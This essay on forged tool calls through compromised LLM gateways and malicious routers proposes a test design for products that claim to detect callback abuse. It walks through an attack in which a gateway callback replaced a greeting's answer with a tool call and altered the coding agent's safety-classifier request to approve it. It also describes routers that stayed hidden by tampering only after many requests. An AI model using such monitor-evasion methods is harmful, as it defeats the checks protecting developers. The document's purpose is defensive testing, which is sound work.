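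Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (June 2026) demonstrates the attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent ran in auto mode, in which a classifier approves each tool call in place of the developer. After taking over the gateway, the researchers installed a malicious callback. When the developer typed "hello", the gateway passed the message to the provider, and the callback replaced the model's answer with a tool call the researchers had chosen.

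Claude Code sent the call to the classifier for a safety check. That request also went through the gateway, where the callback changed it so that the action appeared allowed. Claude Code then ran the call on the developer's computer, which gave the researchers remote control of the machine. An agent normally sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new request, so the provider would have received a record of a tool call that its model never made, but the callback removed that record.

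A safety check that passes through the gateway therefore can't protect against an attacker who controls the gateway. Anthropic's browser results for Auto Mode don't apply here, because they concern instructions hidden in web content.

A product that inspects only prompts can't detect this attack, because the developer's prompt is a greeting, no document contains a hidden instruction, and the model's answer is harmless. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) distinguishes prompt injection, which is meant to influence what the model produces, from a malicious router, which changes a harmless answer before the coding agent reads it. Training a model to resist injection doesn't help either, because the router changes the answer after the model has produced it.

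A product that checks answers can also fail if it runs at the provider, or if the malicious callback acts after it in the gateway. A check on the developer's computer can work because it runs after the callback has altered the answer. In Obsidian's demonstration, the forged command would be easy to detect there because a greeting gives no reason to open a remote connection. Detection is much harder when the forged command resembles the task, for instance when it installs a software package whose name differs slightly from the one the developer needs.

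### How attackers could get that far

LLM Heist assumes that the attacker is already an administrator, and in 2026 several flaws in LiteLLM let ordinary users gain those rights. Obsidian combined three of these flaws and rates the combination 9.9 out of 10 for severity. A user with the default role could create a key with more access than the role allowed, become an administrator and run code on the server. Obsidian reported the flaws in February, and LiteLLM finished fixing them on 25 April.

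Check Point found two more flaws in LiteLLM, an AI gateway. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports that users with read-only access could reach administrative functions, and that any user could make the gateway send a provider's API key to an outside server. ITPro calls both flaws critical, but TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives their severity scores as 8.7 (high) and 5.3 (medium).

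Attackers have tried to exploit some of LiteLLM's flaws soon after publication. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, a notice from LiteLLM's management, describe a database flaw in the code that checks users' keys. According to BestHub's *Low‑Privileged User Can Hijack LiteLLM AI Gateway via a Three‑Step Exploit Chain*, attackers exploited it within 36 hours of disclosure. BestHub also reports that nobody had yet observed Obsidian's chain in a real attack. (BestHub is a secondary source, so both statements need some caution.)

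Many attackers use simpler methods. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes real traffic that probed LiteLLM's administrative interface. Nearly all of it carried no key or a default key from the documentation, and none used a low-privilege account. The attackers were apparently looking for gateways whose owners had never secured them. Some tried to read files, and others tried to create keys or delete models. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* records attempts to make gateways send their master key to an outside server. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that attackers also exploited LiteLLM on decoy servers run by the security company Wiz. These reports don't show how many companies lost control of a gateway, but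 they make LLM Heist's starting point realistic.

An attacker can also put malicious code in the gateway's software before a company installs it. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says these versions were available for about 40 minutes. The malicious code searched for passwords and keys and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. Companies that ran LiteLLM's official container image, a prebuilt copy of the gateway, were not affected.

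The damage was still large. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock analysed a stolen 153 GB archive and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) cites Wiz's finding that attackers began testing stolen secrets within as little as 24 hours.

Accounts of the March attack differ. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) says the malicious code had access to every request and response on affected systems. LiteLLM describes a program that stole secrets and doesn't mention changed answers. Code inside the gateway could have read the traffic, but the attack provides evidence only of theft, not of forged tool calls.

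On 21 October attackers succeeded again, through LiteLLM's own release system. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that the system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a company that checked the signature before installing it would have found nothing wrong.

### Routers that alter tool calls

Obsidian's attack was a demonstration, but researchers have also caught real intermediaries changing tool calls. *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), by Hanzhi Liu, Shou and colleagues, examined 28 paid and 400 free routers, which are services that resell or relay access to AI models. Help Net Security reports that nine of them (about 2%), one paid and eight free, put malicious code into tool calls.

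The researchers also sent Amazon cloud credentials through the routers as bait. Seventeen of the free routers used them, and one router emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the researchers had planted. Comparing answers would not have revealed this kind of theft, because it does not change the answers.

One router changed instructions only after 50 earlier requests, so a tester who stopped after 40 would have found nothing. Another changed them only in sessions where the agent ran commands without a person's approval. The 2% is therefore probably too low for the routers in the sample. It also can't be applied to a company's own gateway, because an attacker would have to compromise that gateway first, while an unknown reseller may be malicious from the start.

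Most users affected by a forged call would have no chance to reject it. In a separate experiment, the researchers set up weakly protected relays and observed 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passing through them. In 401 of these (91%), the agent ran commands without asking for approval. The sessions came from people using unauthorised relays, so the share may be lower among companies.

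### The traces, and which ones survive

After an attack, the attacker can remove the callback and restore the old settings. The investigator then needs records stored where the attacker could not change them.

| Trace | Possible innocent cause | After the attacker restores the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative log entries, such as a new administrator or an edited setting | Routine maintenance | Remain unless the attacker deletes them; a copy on another system is safer |
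| Changed settings or program files on the gateway | An update or a new legitimate callback | Disappear from the server, but remain in backups and file-monitoring records made during the attack |
| New outbound destinations | A new provider or logging service | Remain in network logs kept outside the gateway |
| A difference between the provider's answer and the one the agent received | The gateway converted the format | Remains if both ends kept a record |
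| Unexplained billing | Heavier use or a software fault | Remains in the provider's records |
| Unexpected programs or connections on the agent's computer | The agent's ordinary work | Remain if the logs are stored elsewhere, since the attacker may control that computer too |

**Administrative logs** may be incomplete even before anybody deletes anything. Obsidian notes that callbacks loaded from the gateway's configuration file never appear in its administrative console. An attacker who can run code on the server can change that file directly, without using the console. Deletion is a real risk as well. In its first account of the October attack, as Help Net Security reported it, LiteLLM said the attacker used an engineer's account to delete records of the release process, which left investigators with fewer logs. (LiteLLM later said that parts of its early statements were inaccurate or incomplete.)

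**Changed files** are easier to find if the company regularly compares the gateway with a known good copy. Obsidian recommends checking the program code as well as the settings. The comparison finds a callback that an attacker added after installation, but it would have missed the October attack because the "good" copy would itself have been malicious. A monthly comparison would also miss a callback that an attacker installed and removed between checks.

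**Outbound destinations** would have revealed the March malware, because it contacted a domain that LiteLLM doesn't own. A forged tool call doesn't need such a connection, because it returns to the agent by the same route as any other answer. Any suspicious connection would start from the developer's computer. A company that monitors only the gateway's traffic could therefore catch the theft of keys but miss the takeover of its developers' machines.

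**A changed answer** comes closest to proving the attack. If the provider's record contains a greeting and the agent's record contains a command, something between the provider and the agent changed the answer. A difference in the text isn't enough, because gateways routinely convert messages between providers' formats. The investigator has to check whether the agent received the same tool calls the provider sent, with the same contents, and allow for legitimate callbacks, such as one that removes personal data from answers.

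Keeping these records also risks exposing secrets. In March 2026 LiteLLM disclosed a fault, separate from the malicious packages, that could copy users' keys into its logs. In its first account of the October attack, the company said the attacker had taken engineers' access tokens from the logs of its own internal gateway. A company that stores every answer to catch tampering may also be storing secrets that an attacker could steal. Storing a short digital fingerprint of each tool call instead would allow most of the comparison and expose much less.

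**Billing records** are weak evidence that an answer was changed, since replacing an answer need not use any more of the provider's service. They are more useful for catching stolen keys. When Liu, Shou and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, strangers used it to process 100 million tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. An unusually low bill can also be a sign that an attacker is rerouting requests to another server, because the gateway may count usage that the provider never received.

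Bills can also rise without an attack. For six days in July 2026, a fault in LiteLLM stopped Claude Code users on Amazon's Bedrock service from reusing stored prompts properly. Some teams' daily spending doubled or tripled for the same work, although the answers remained correct. A detector that treated a doubled bill as an attack would have raised a false alarm for each of those teams.

Defenders can create one more trace by planting bait, as the router researchers did. If a company sends a unique, worthless credential through its gateway and nowhere else, any attempt to use it suggests that somebody read the traffic. The service that issued the credential records the attempt, and an attacker at the gateway can't normally change those records. Bait produces no trace if the attacker only alters answers or is careful enough not to use the credential.

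### Evidence on detecting callback abuse

Searches for work on LiteLLM attacks and malicious routers found no published test of how well any product detects callback abuse. Such a test may exist, but a vendor that quotes a detection rate for this attack should have to name the test behind it. Liu, Shou and colleagues counted malicious routers but did not measure how many a product would flag. Obsidian showed that a forged call could get past Claude Code's classifier, but one demonstration doesn't establish how often the classifier fails.

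Vendors already offer ways to detect callback abuse. Security Arsenal's *Securing LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) responded to LLM Heist with detection rules for running programs and outbound connections. These rules could catch an attacker who starts a new program on the gateway or sends keys to an unfamiliar server. They are less likely to catch a callback that runs inside the gateway's existing program and changes answers that are still sent by their normal route. A buyer can't know how much of the attack the rules cover without a test of both kinds of behaviour.

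Other proposals aim to prevent tampering or make it obvious. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* suggests running the router in a sealed part of the processor that can prove to the agent which code it contains. That proof would have to cover the callbacks, because approved gateway software could otherwise load an attacker's code. Providers could also sign their tool calls, which would let the agent reject a forged one without needing logs. A gateway that converts an answer into another provider's format would break the signature, so it would have to pass on the signed original as well.

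## What a credible test of callback-abuse detection needs

A vendor can say that its product "detects callback abuse" whether the product detects a strange new program on a gateway or blocks an odd command on a developer's laptop. These two kinds of product watch different machines, and each could miss everything the other catches. The claim therefore has to be split into parts that a tester can check.

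The design below is a proposal, not a published standard. Most of its rules follow AMTSO's draft guidelines, but it applies them to attacks the draft doesn't cover. The draft lists API gateways among the products a laboratory might test, but its attack vectors don't include a gateway that an attacker has taken over.

### Four claims in one phrase

| Claim | What has happened | Where the evidence is |
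|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised change | Somebody has added or edited a callback without approval | The gateway's files, settings and logs |
| Rerouted traffic | Requests, or copies of them, go to a destination the company hasn't approved | The network around the gateway and the provider's records |
| Altered answer | The user receives text that differs from the model's in a way no approved callback explains | Records from both ends of the connection |
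| Forged tool call | The agent receives a tool call that the model didn't make, or one with changed contents | Records from both ends, and the agent's computer |

A product that monitors the gateway's files may catch an unauthorised change without detecting whether any answer was altered. If attackers hide code in an official release of the gateway, no settings change, so only a product that inspects traffic or answers can detect the attack. The tester should therefore score each claim separately and publish no total. If a vendor makes only one of the claims, the report should mark the other three "not claimed".

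The closest published test, *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), concerns forged tool calls. It changed code in the answers that a relay passed to coding agents, then tried several generic detection methods on the changed code. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best method flagged 30% of 353 rewritten solutions to programming exercises and 9% of rewritten repairs to Django, a web framework. That method, a perplexity filter, looks for text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but the rewritten code was ordinary, working code. The test covered research methods, not commercial products, but the result suggests that a product can't rely on the contents of a tool call and needs some evidence of where the call came from.

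### The testbed

The testbed is an isolated network with a gateway, an agent on a disposable computer, and stand-ins for the model provider and the attacker's server. The tester gives the attacker an administrator account at the start, because LiteLLM has fixed the flaws that Obsidian Security used to gain one.

The stand-in provider accepts requests in a real provider's format and returns prepared answers. The same task always gets the same answer, so the tester knows what the agent should have received. Prepared answers also rule out model refusals, which play no part in callback abuse. They are less varied than real ones, so the tester should repeat perhaps a tenth of the runs with a real model.

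Each run uses its own fake access key, so if a key turns up on the attacker's server, the tester knows which run leaked it. The malicious callbacks only create a marker file or contact the attacker's server, which is enough to prove that a harmful version would have worked.

### Establishing what happened

The stand-in provider records every answer and signs the record with a key that the gateway never holds. A small program on the agent's computer records what arrives, before the agent acts on it. After the run, the tester compares the two records. If a vendor disputes a result, anyone can use the signature to confirm that nobody edited the provider's record.

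Products must not have access to these records, because the records contain the correct answers. A product that claims to compare both ends of the connection has to collect its own evidence.

The comparison also has to ignore harmless reformatting. Luo and colleagues did this for tool calls by reducing each answer to its execution contract, which consists of the ordered tool calls, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. Signing the whole answer led the agent's side to reject honest traffic when the gateway had only reordered some fields. Signing only the contract caused no false rejections in 694 untampered responses with reordered fields and changed spacing. None of those responses had been converted between providers' formats, so a tester has to check that case before trusting the comparison.

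Their signature leaves out ordinary text, which the tester needs for altered answers. Here the tester has an advantage over a real company, because it knows every approved callback and can run them alone on the provider's recorded answer. If $a$ is that answer, $f$ the approved callbacks, $r$ what the agent received and $N$ a function that removes differences in formatting, tampering has occurred when

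$$N(r) \neq N(f(a))$$

This works only if the approved callbacks give the same output every time, so the tester should choose ones that do.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes something similar for live systems. Each trusted intermediary signs a receipt for the change it makes, and the recipient can follow the receipts from the original answer to the delivered one. But a receipt doesn't prove the change was reasonable, and an attacker who controls the gateway may also control its signing key. The testbed's ground truth therefore can't depend on anything the gateway signs.

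When an answer arrives in pieces, Guan links them in a chain of digital fingerprints, so a missing or reordered piece breaks the chain. A gateway that harmlessly joins two pieces also breaks it, so the simplest solution for the tester is to compare complete answers after the agent has assembled them.

Rerouting is easier to establish. If the agent has an answer to a request that the provider never received, another server supplied it. If the provider received the request but the fake key made for that run also reached the attacker's server, the gateway sent a copy there.

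A passing software test isn't evidence that an answer arrived intact. When Luo and colleagues tampered with solutions to programming exercises to add a security weakness, 99.7% of the tampered solutions that passed the public tests contained it. The tester has to look at what the agent received and ran. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* addresses the same question for coding agents.

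### Why the provider's record is necessary

A tester could skip the provider's record and compare the gateway's answers with those from the official service. Wu, Zhao and colleagues did this in *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) for 20 commercial relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked each relay questions that the official model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to get wrong, and flagged relays whose accuracy differed from the official service's.

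Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 relay-model pairs, and seven of the pairs gained or lost a flag. Some relays may really have changed, but the method doesn't show which model answered or why the accuracy differed. It is also less reliable when only some requests are rerouted. In a simulation, they replaced some of Astra's answers with those of a cheaper model, Luna. The method detected the substitution every time when Luna supplied all the answers, but only 4% of the time when Luna supplied a quarter of them.

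Testing found no confirmed cases of injected content in 3,332 responses, but the requests were harmless and standalone, and a malicious relay might wait for a better target. This method can give a company a reason to avoid a reseller, but it is too uncertain to serve as ground truth for scoring products.

### The scenarios and their innocent twins

Every attack in the test needs a legitimate counterpart that resembles it.

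| Abuse | What the attacker does | Legitimate look-alike | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised change | Installs a callback that runs but changes nothing | An administrator adds an approved logging callback | 4 |
| Rerouted traffic | Sends some requests to the attacker's server | The company switches to a new provider as planned | 4 |
| Altered answer | Replaces the name of a recommended software package | An approved callback removes customers' names | 4 |
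| Forged tool call | Adds a command or changes an existing one | An approved callback restricts a command to the project's folder | 8 |

The variants combine four abuses with three conditions: whether the attacker leaves the changed settings in place or restores them after an hour, whether the attacker uses a newly created administrator account or an existing one, and whether the agent checks tool calls before running them. This gives 32 combinations. The agent's check can affect only forged tool calls, so 12 combinations are redundant and 20 remain.

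The agent's check has to use its own connection, so that the gateway can't alter it as it did in Obsidian's demonstration. If the check blocks the forged call, the agent gets credit for the block, but the product can still get credit for detecting the attack.

The harmless look-alikes must vary in the same ways as the attacks. A technician sometimes makes a change and reverses it an hour later, and a new employee sometimes gets an administrator account. If new accounts appear only in the attacks, a product could get a perfect score by flagging every new administrator, and its customers would get an alert each time they hired one.

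Ordinary gateway use provides plenty of harmless cases for a test. LiteLLM's *Team/Key Based Logging*, a page of the gateway's documentation, explains that a team's own administrator can add or remove its logging callbacks, and gives the example of a team that switches logging off to comply with data-protection law. LiteLLM's *Dynamic Callback Management* describes how to disable callbacks for a single request. A gap in the logs could therefore come from an attacker or from a team with a legitimate reason to turn logging off. Traffic can also move between providers without anyone changing a setting, because the gateway's router handles fallback, according to LaunchDarkly's tutorial.

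AWS also used pairs in a test of AI models that look for security flaws in code. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* reports that many samples came in vulnerable and safe versions that differed slightly. With a direct prompt, the 12 models generally found nearly all the real flaws but also flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe code. A test with only vulnerable code would have made them look excellent. When AWS asked the models to prove that an attacker could exploit each flaw, false alarms fell by 17 to 74 percentage points, but the models then missed between 7% and 44% of the real flaws.

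The models did worst when something outside the code, such as a network rule, made the code safe. Callback abuse is an extreme case of this, because an approved change and an unapproved one can be otherwise identical. No product can distinguish them without the approval records. The tester should therefore give the same list of approved changes to every product that can use one, and report which products used it. The list must also include some approved changes that nobody makes, so that a product can't treat any mention of a callback as approval.

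### Installing the products and checking the baseline

The tester installs each product where its vendor recommends, whether on the gateway, the network, the agent's computer or a system that collects logs. The vendor confirms the settings, and then nobody changes them. Some products learn what normal traffic looks like, so every product gets the same period of ordinary work, perhaps two weeks, before the attacks begin. After each run, the tester restores that learned state instead of wiping it.

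The tester runs every scenario with the products off, both before and after the main test. In these runs, the malicious callback has to produce its marker, the approved changes have to work, and the agent has to finish its normal tasks. If the attacker restores the settings in a scenario, the tester also confirms that the gateway's files match the original copy, because otherwise a product might be detecting something the attacker forgot to remove.

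The baseline should also test the comparison used to establish ground truth. The tester alters some answers in known ways, passes others through approved callbacks, and checks that the comparison classifies every answer correctly. An error in the comparison would count against every product.

The test should also include free controls. A script that compares the gateway's files with a good copy every few minutes, along with a list of permitted outbound destinations, could catch many unauthorised changes and some rerouting. A product that detects no more than these controls offers little to a buyer who can set them up. For forged tool calls, the signature scheme that Luo and colleagues tested is a demanding comparison, since it rejected every tampered response and added about 3 milliseconds to each call. It needs a signing component on the provider's side, so few buyers could use it today.

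Some products prevent tampering without raising an alert. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* reports that its sealed router blocked all four attacks the researchers tried. A test report should credit a product like this for prevention and, if the product recorded nothing, say so.

### Timing the alert and judging what it says

The tester records when the attacker installs the callback, when the first altered answer or rerouted request leaves the gateway, when the harm occurs and when the product raises an alert. All the machines need synchronised clocks. A vendor can make a slow alert look fast by choosing a convenient starting point, as OpenAI's record of the Hugging Face attack showed, so the test report should give the alert's delay measured from both installation and first harm. It should also state how many alerts came before the harm.

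An alert only counts if it has something to do with the attack. A noisy product will raise one at about the right time by luck. If a product raises 20 unrelated alerts a day at random times, the chance that at least one falls in any given hour is

$$1-e^{-20/24} \approx 0.57$$

or about 57%. With a one-hour window and no check on the content of alerts, this product would appear to detect more than half of all attacks.

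The tester should therefore sort alerts by how useful they are to the security team. The most useful alerts identify the gateway and the changed callback, setting or account. Less useful ones report only a symptom, such as an unusual connection from a developer's laptop. Such an alert is correct, but a team that acts on it may wipe the laptop and reconnect it to a gateway that still forges tool calls. Two people who don't know which runs were attacks should sort the alerts independently, and the tester should report how often they disagreed.

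### What the gateway's audit log can support

Many products will rely on the gateway's own record of administrative changes, so the test has to establish what that record contains. LiteLLM's *Audit Logs* says the gateway tracks changes to keys, teams, users and models, but it doesn't list callbacks. Adding a logging service to a team may be recorded as a change to the team, but adding a callback to the gateway's configuration file may leave no entry. The file matters because the documented interface for teams accepts only named logging services, so an attacker has to add their own code another way.

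The log may also name the wrong person. Before LiteLLM 1.84.0, anyone who called the administrative interface could choose the name logged beside a change. LiteLLM now ignores the chosen name unless the caller's key or team has permission to set it. In the runs with an existing administrator, the tester should check that the log names the account the attacker used.

Audit logging is part of LiteLLM's paid Enterprise version, and one setting turns it off. The gateway can copy the log to separate storage, which protects entries from somebody who later edits the gateway's database. However, it sends the copies in batches and holds the credentials for the storage. A company should let the gateway add files to that storage but not change or delete them. A tester should check whether entries from the last minutes before an attack reach it.

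After each run, the tester notes whether the log contained the change, showed the right account and survived in the outside copy. Readers can then tell whether a product missed the evidence or had none to read. If it had none, the gateway's developer may need to improve the logging, and another detection product that reads the same log won't help.

### An adaptive round and a different gateway

The fixed scenarios show how a product handles an attacker who doesn't know it is there. In a separate round, a skilled attacker gets the product's public documentation and 20 tries at each of the 20 variants. After each try, the attacker learns only whether the product raised an alert. The attacker might change one answer in 50, act only when the agent runs commands without approval, or switch off the audit log before doing anything else. The report gives the results for this round separately, by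 number of tries.

An attacker can disguise a changed tool call by having the model reword the surrounding text so that the style matches, but Luo and colleagues point out that this roughly doubles the tokens used on that turn. A product that monitors usage could notice the increase, though it would need to allow for other causes. Wu and colleagues found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests, and they couldn't determine why.

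A product might also do well because its developers know LiteLLM's file names and log formats. To check this, the tester runs each variant on another gateway before vendors can write rules for it. One candidate is new-api, an open-source gateway on which Luo and colleagues carried out both their attacks and their defence. Gateways also log different events. According to its *Audit Logs*, the DeltaLLM gateway records changes to prompts and route groups as well as to models, keys and membership, so rerouting may be easier to see there. If a product detects nearly every abuse on LiteLLM and few elsewhere, its vendor can fairly claim only that it detects callback abuse on LiteLLM.

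### How many runs are enough

AMTSO asks testers for statistics on the confidence and error margin of their results but sets no sample size. The arithmetic is simple when a product misses nothing. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent runs is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

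$$m = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a miss | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A product advertised with a perfect result from 30 runs could therefore miss nearly one attack in ten. One miss in those runs would raise the limit to about 15%.

A test with 300 attacks, divided equally among the four claims, gives 75 runs per claim. If a product misses none of the forged tool calls, the test shows only that its miss rate for them is below about 4%. Dividing the 300 attacks among the 20 variants gives 15 runs each, and a product with no misses on a variant could still have a miss rate of up to 18% for it. To show a miss rate below 1% for every claim, the tester needs 1,200 runs with no misses.

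The runs also have to be independent, so the tester can't install the same callback 300 times. Each run should differ in the callback's code, the task, the time of day and the number of requests before the callback acts. The formula doesn't apply to the adaptive round, where each try depends on the last.

False alerts need a similar calculation. If a large company makes 200 legitimate changes a week to its gateways and the product wrongly flags 2% of them, its security team gets four false alerts, which take two hours to investigate at half an hour each. The team might see one real attack a year among about 200 false alerts, but many companies would accept that because somebody can investigate four alerts a week properly.

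At the same false-positive rate, a product that checks every answer instead of every change would raise far more false alerts, with 2,000 for every 100,000 answers.

The 2% is uncertain. If a tester stages 200 legitimate changes and the product flags four, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%, or from one to ten false alerts a week. The staged changes are also harder than most real ones. A product that asks a general AI model whether a callback's code looks dangerous could do much worse. The lowest false-positive rate AWS found with direct prompting was 41%. If the product flagged legitimate changes at that rate, the team would get 82 false alerts a week. Help Net Security stresses that AWS tested models in a single pass and not complete products, which may do much better.

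### Cost, disclosure and narrowness

The runs require little money or labour, although vendors and laboratories could object that the test as a whole is a lot of work for one kind of attack. The stand-in provider charges nothing, and software can install the callbacks and reset the machines. At ten minutes a run, 300 attacks and 300 legitimate changes take 100 hours per product. Waiting 24 hours per run for slow alerts extends the same 600 runs to 30 days, even on 20 copies of the testbed. A laboratory could shorten this by allowing an hour for most runs and the full day for a random sample. Building the testbed takes skilled labour, but laboratories can share it, and Luo and colleagues have published theirs.

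The test could also teach attackers, although the general method is already public and the test needs no unpatched flaw, since the attacker begins as an administrator. What each product missed is more sensitive. AMTSO wants testers to follow responsible disclosure before publication. The laboratory can send each vendor the cases its product missed, wait 90 days and then publish the results by scenario without the callbacks' code. For its benchmark, AWS instead released the samples but kept the labels secret.

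The test also doesn't measure the security of agents in general, since a product could pass it and still miss every poisoned email. But some of its results apply beyond callbacks. An agent that receives a forged tool call is in the same position whether the cause is a callback, a malicious software release or a malicious router, so a product that detects the forgery from the agent's side should detect it in all three cases. Results for detecting unauthorised changes to the company's settings don't carry over, because the other two attacks don't change those settings.

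The forged-call scenarios would matter less if providers signed their tool calls. Altered text would remain a problem unless the signature covered it too. Stolen prompts would remain a problem either way, since a signature doesn't stop anyone from reading them.

### A minimum version for buyers

A company that wants to check one product before buying it can leave out the signed records, the different gateway and the adaptive round. It needs about a week of work from somebody who can write a simple callback, plus a month of waiting.

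1. Copy the company's gateway and its settings to an isolated network, with invented keys in place of the real ones. Connect it to one disposable computer running the agent and to a small server that returns prepared answers and logs them where the gateway can't reach.
2. With the product off, confirm that each of the four abuses works and that ordinary tasks finish.
3. Install the product, let the vendor confirm the settings, and keep the scenarios secret from the vendor.
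4. Stage each abuse from an existing administrator account, once leaving the settings changed and once restoring them. Do this with three different callbacks and tasks, which makes 24 attacks.
5. Stage a legitimate look-alike for each attack.
6. Run the product on the real gateway for four weeks, in a mode that raises alerts but blocks nothing, and count the false ones.

For each attack, the buyer records whether an alert came, how long it took and whether it pointed to the gateway. Comparing the server's log with the agent's shows which answers changed.

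Twenty-four attacks are too few to prove that a product is good. Even if it detects all of them, its overall miss rate could still be almost 12%, and with only six runs per claim, its miss rate on any one claim could be as high as 39%. A small test is much better at exposing a false claim. If a product really detected 90% of forged tool calls, it would miss three or more out of six less than 2% of the time. A buyer who sees three misses can ask the vendor to explain each one, using the logs, before signing.
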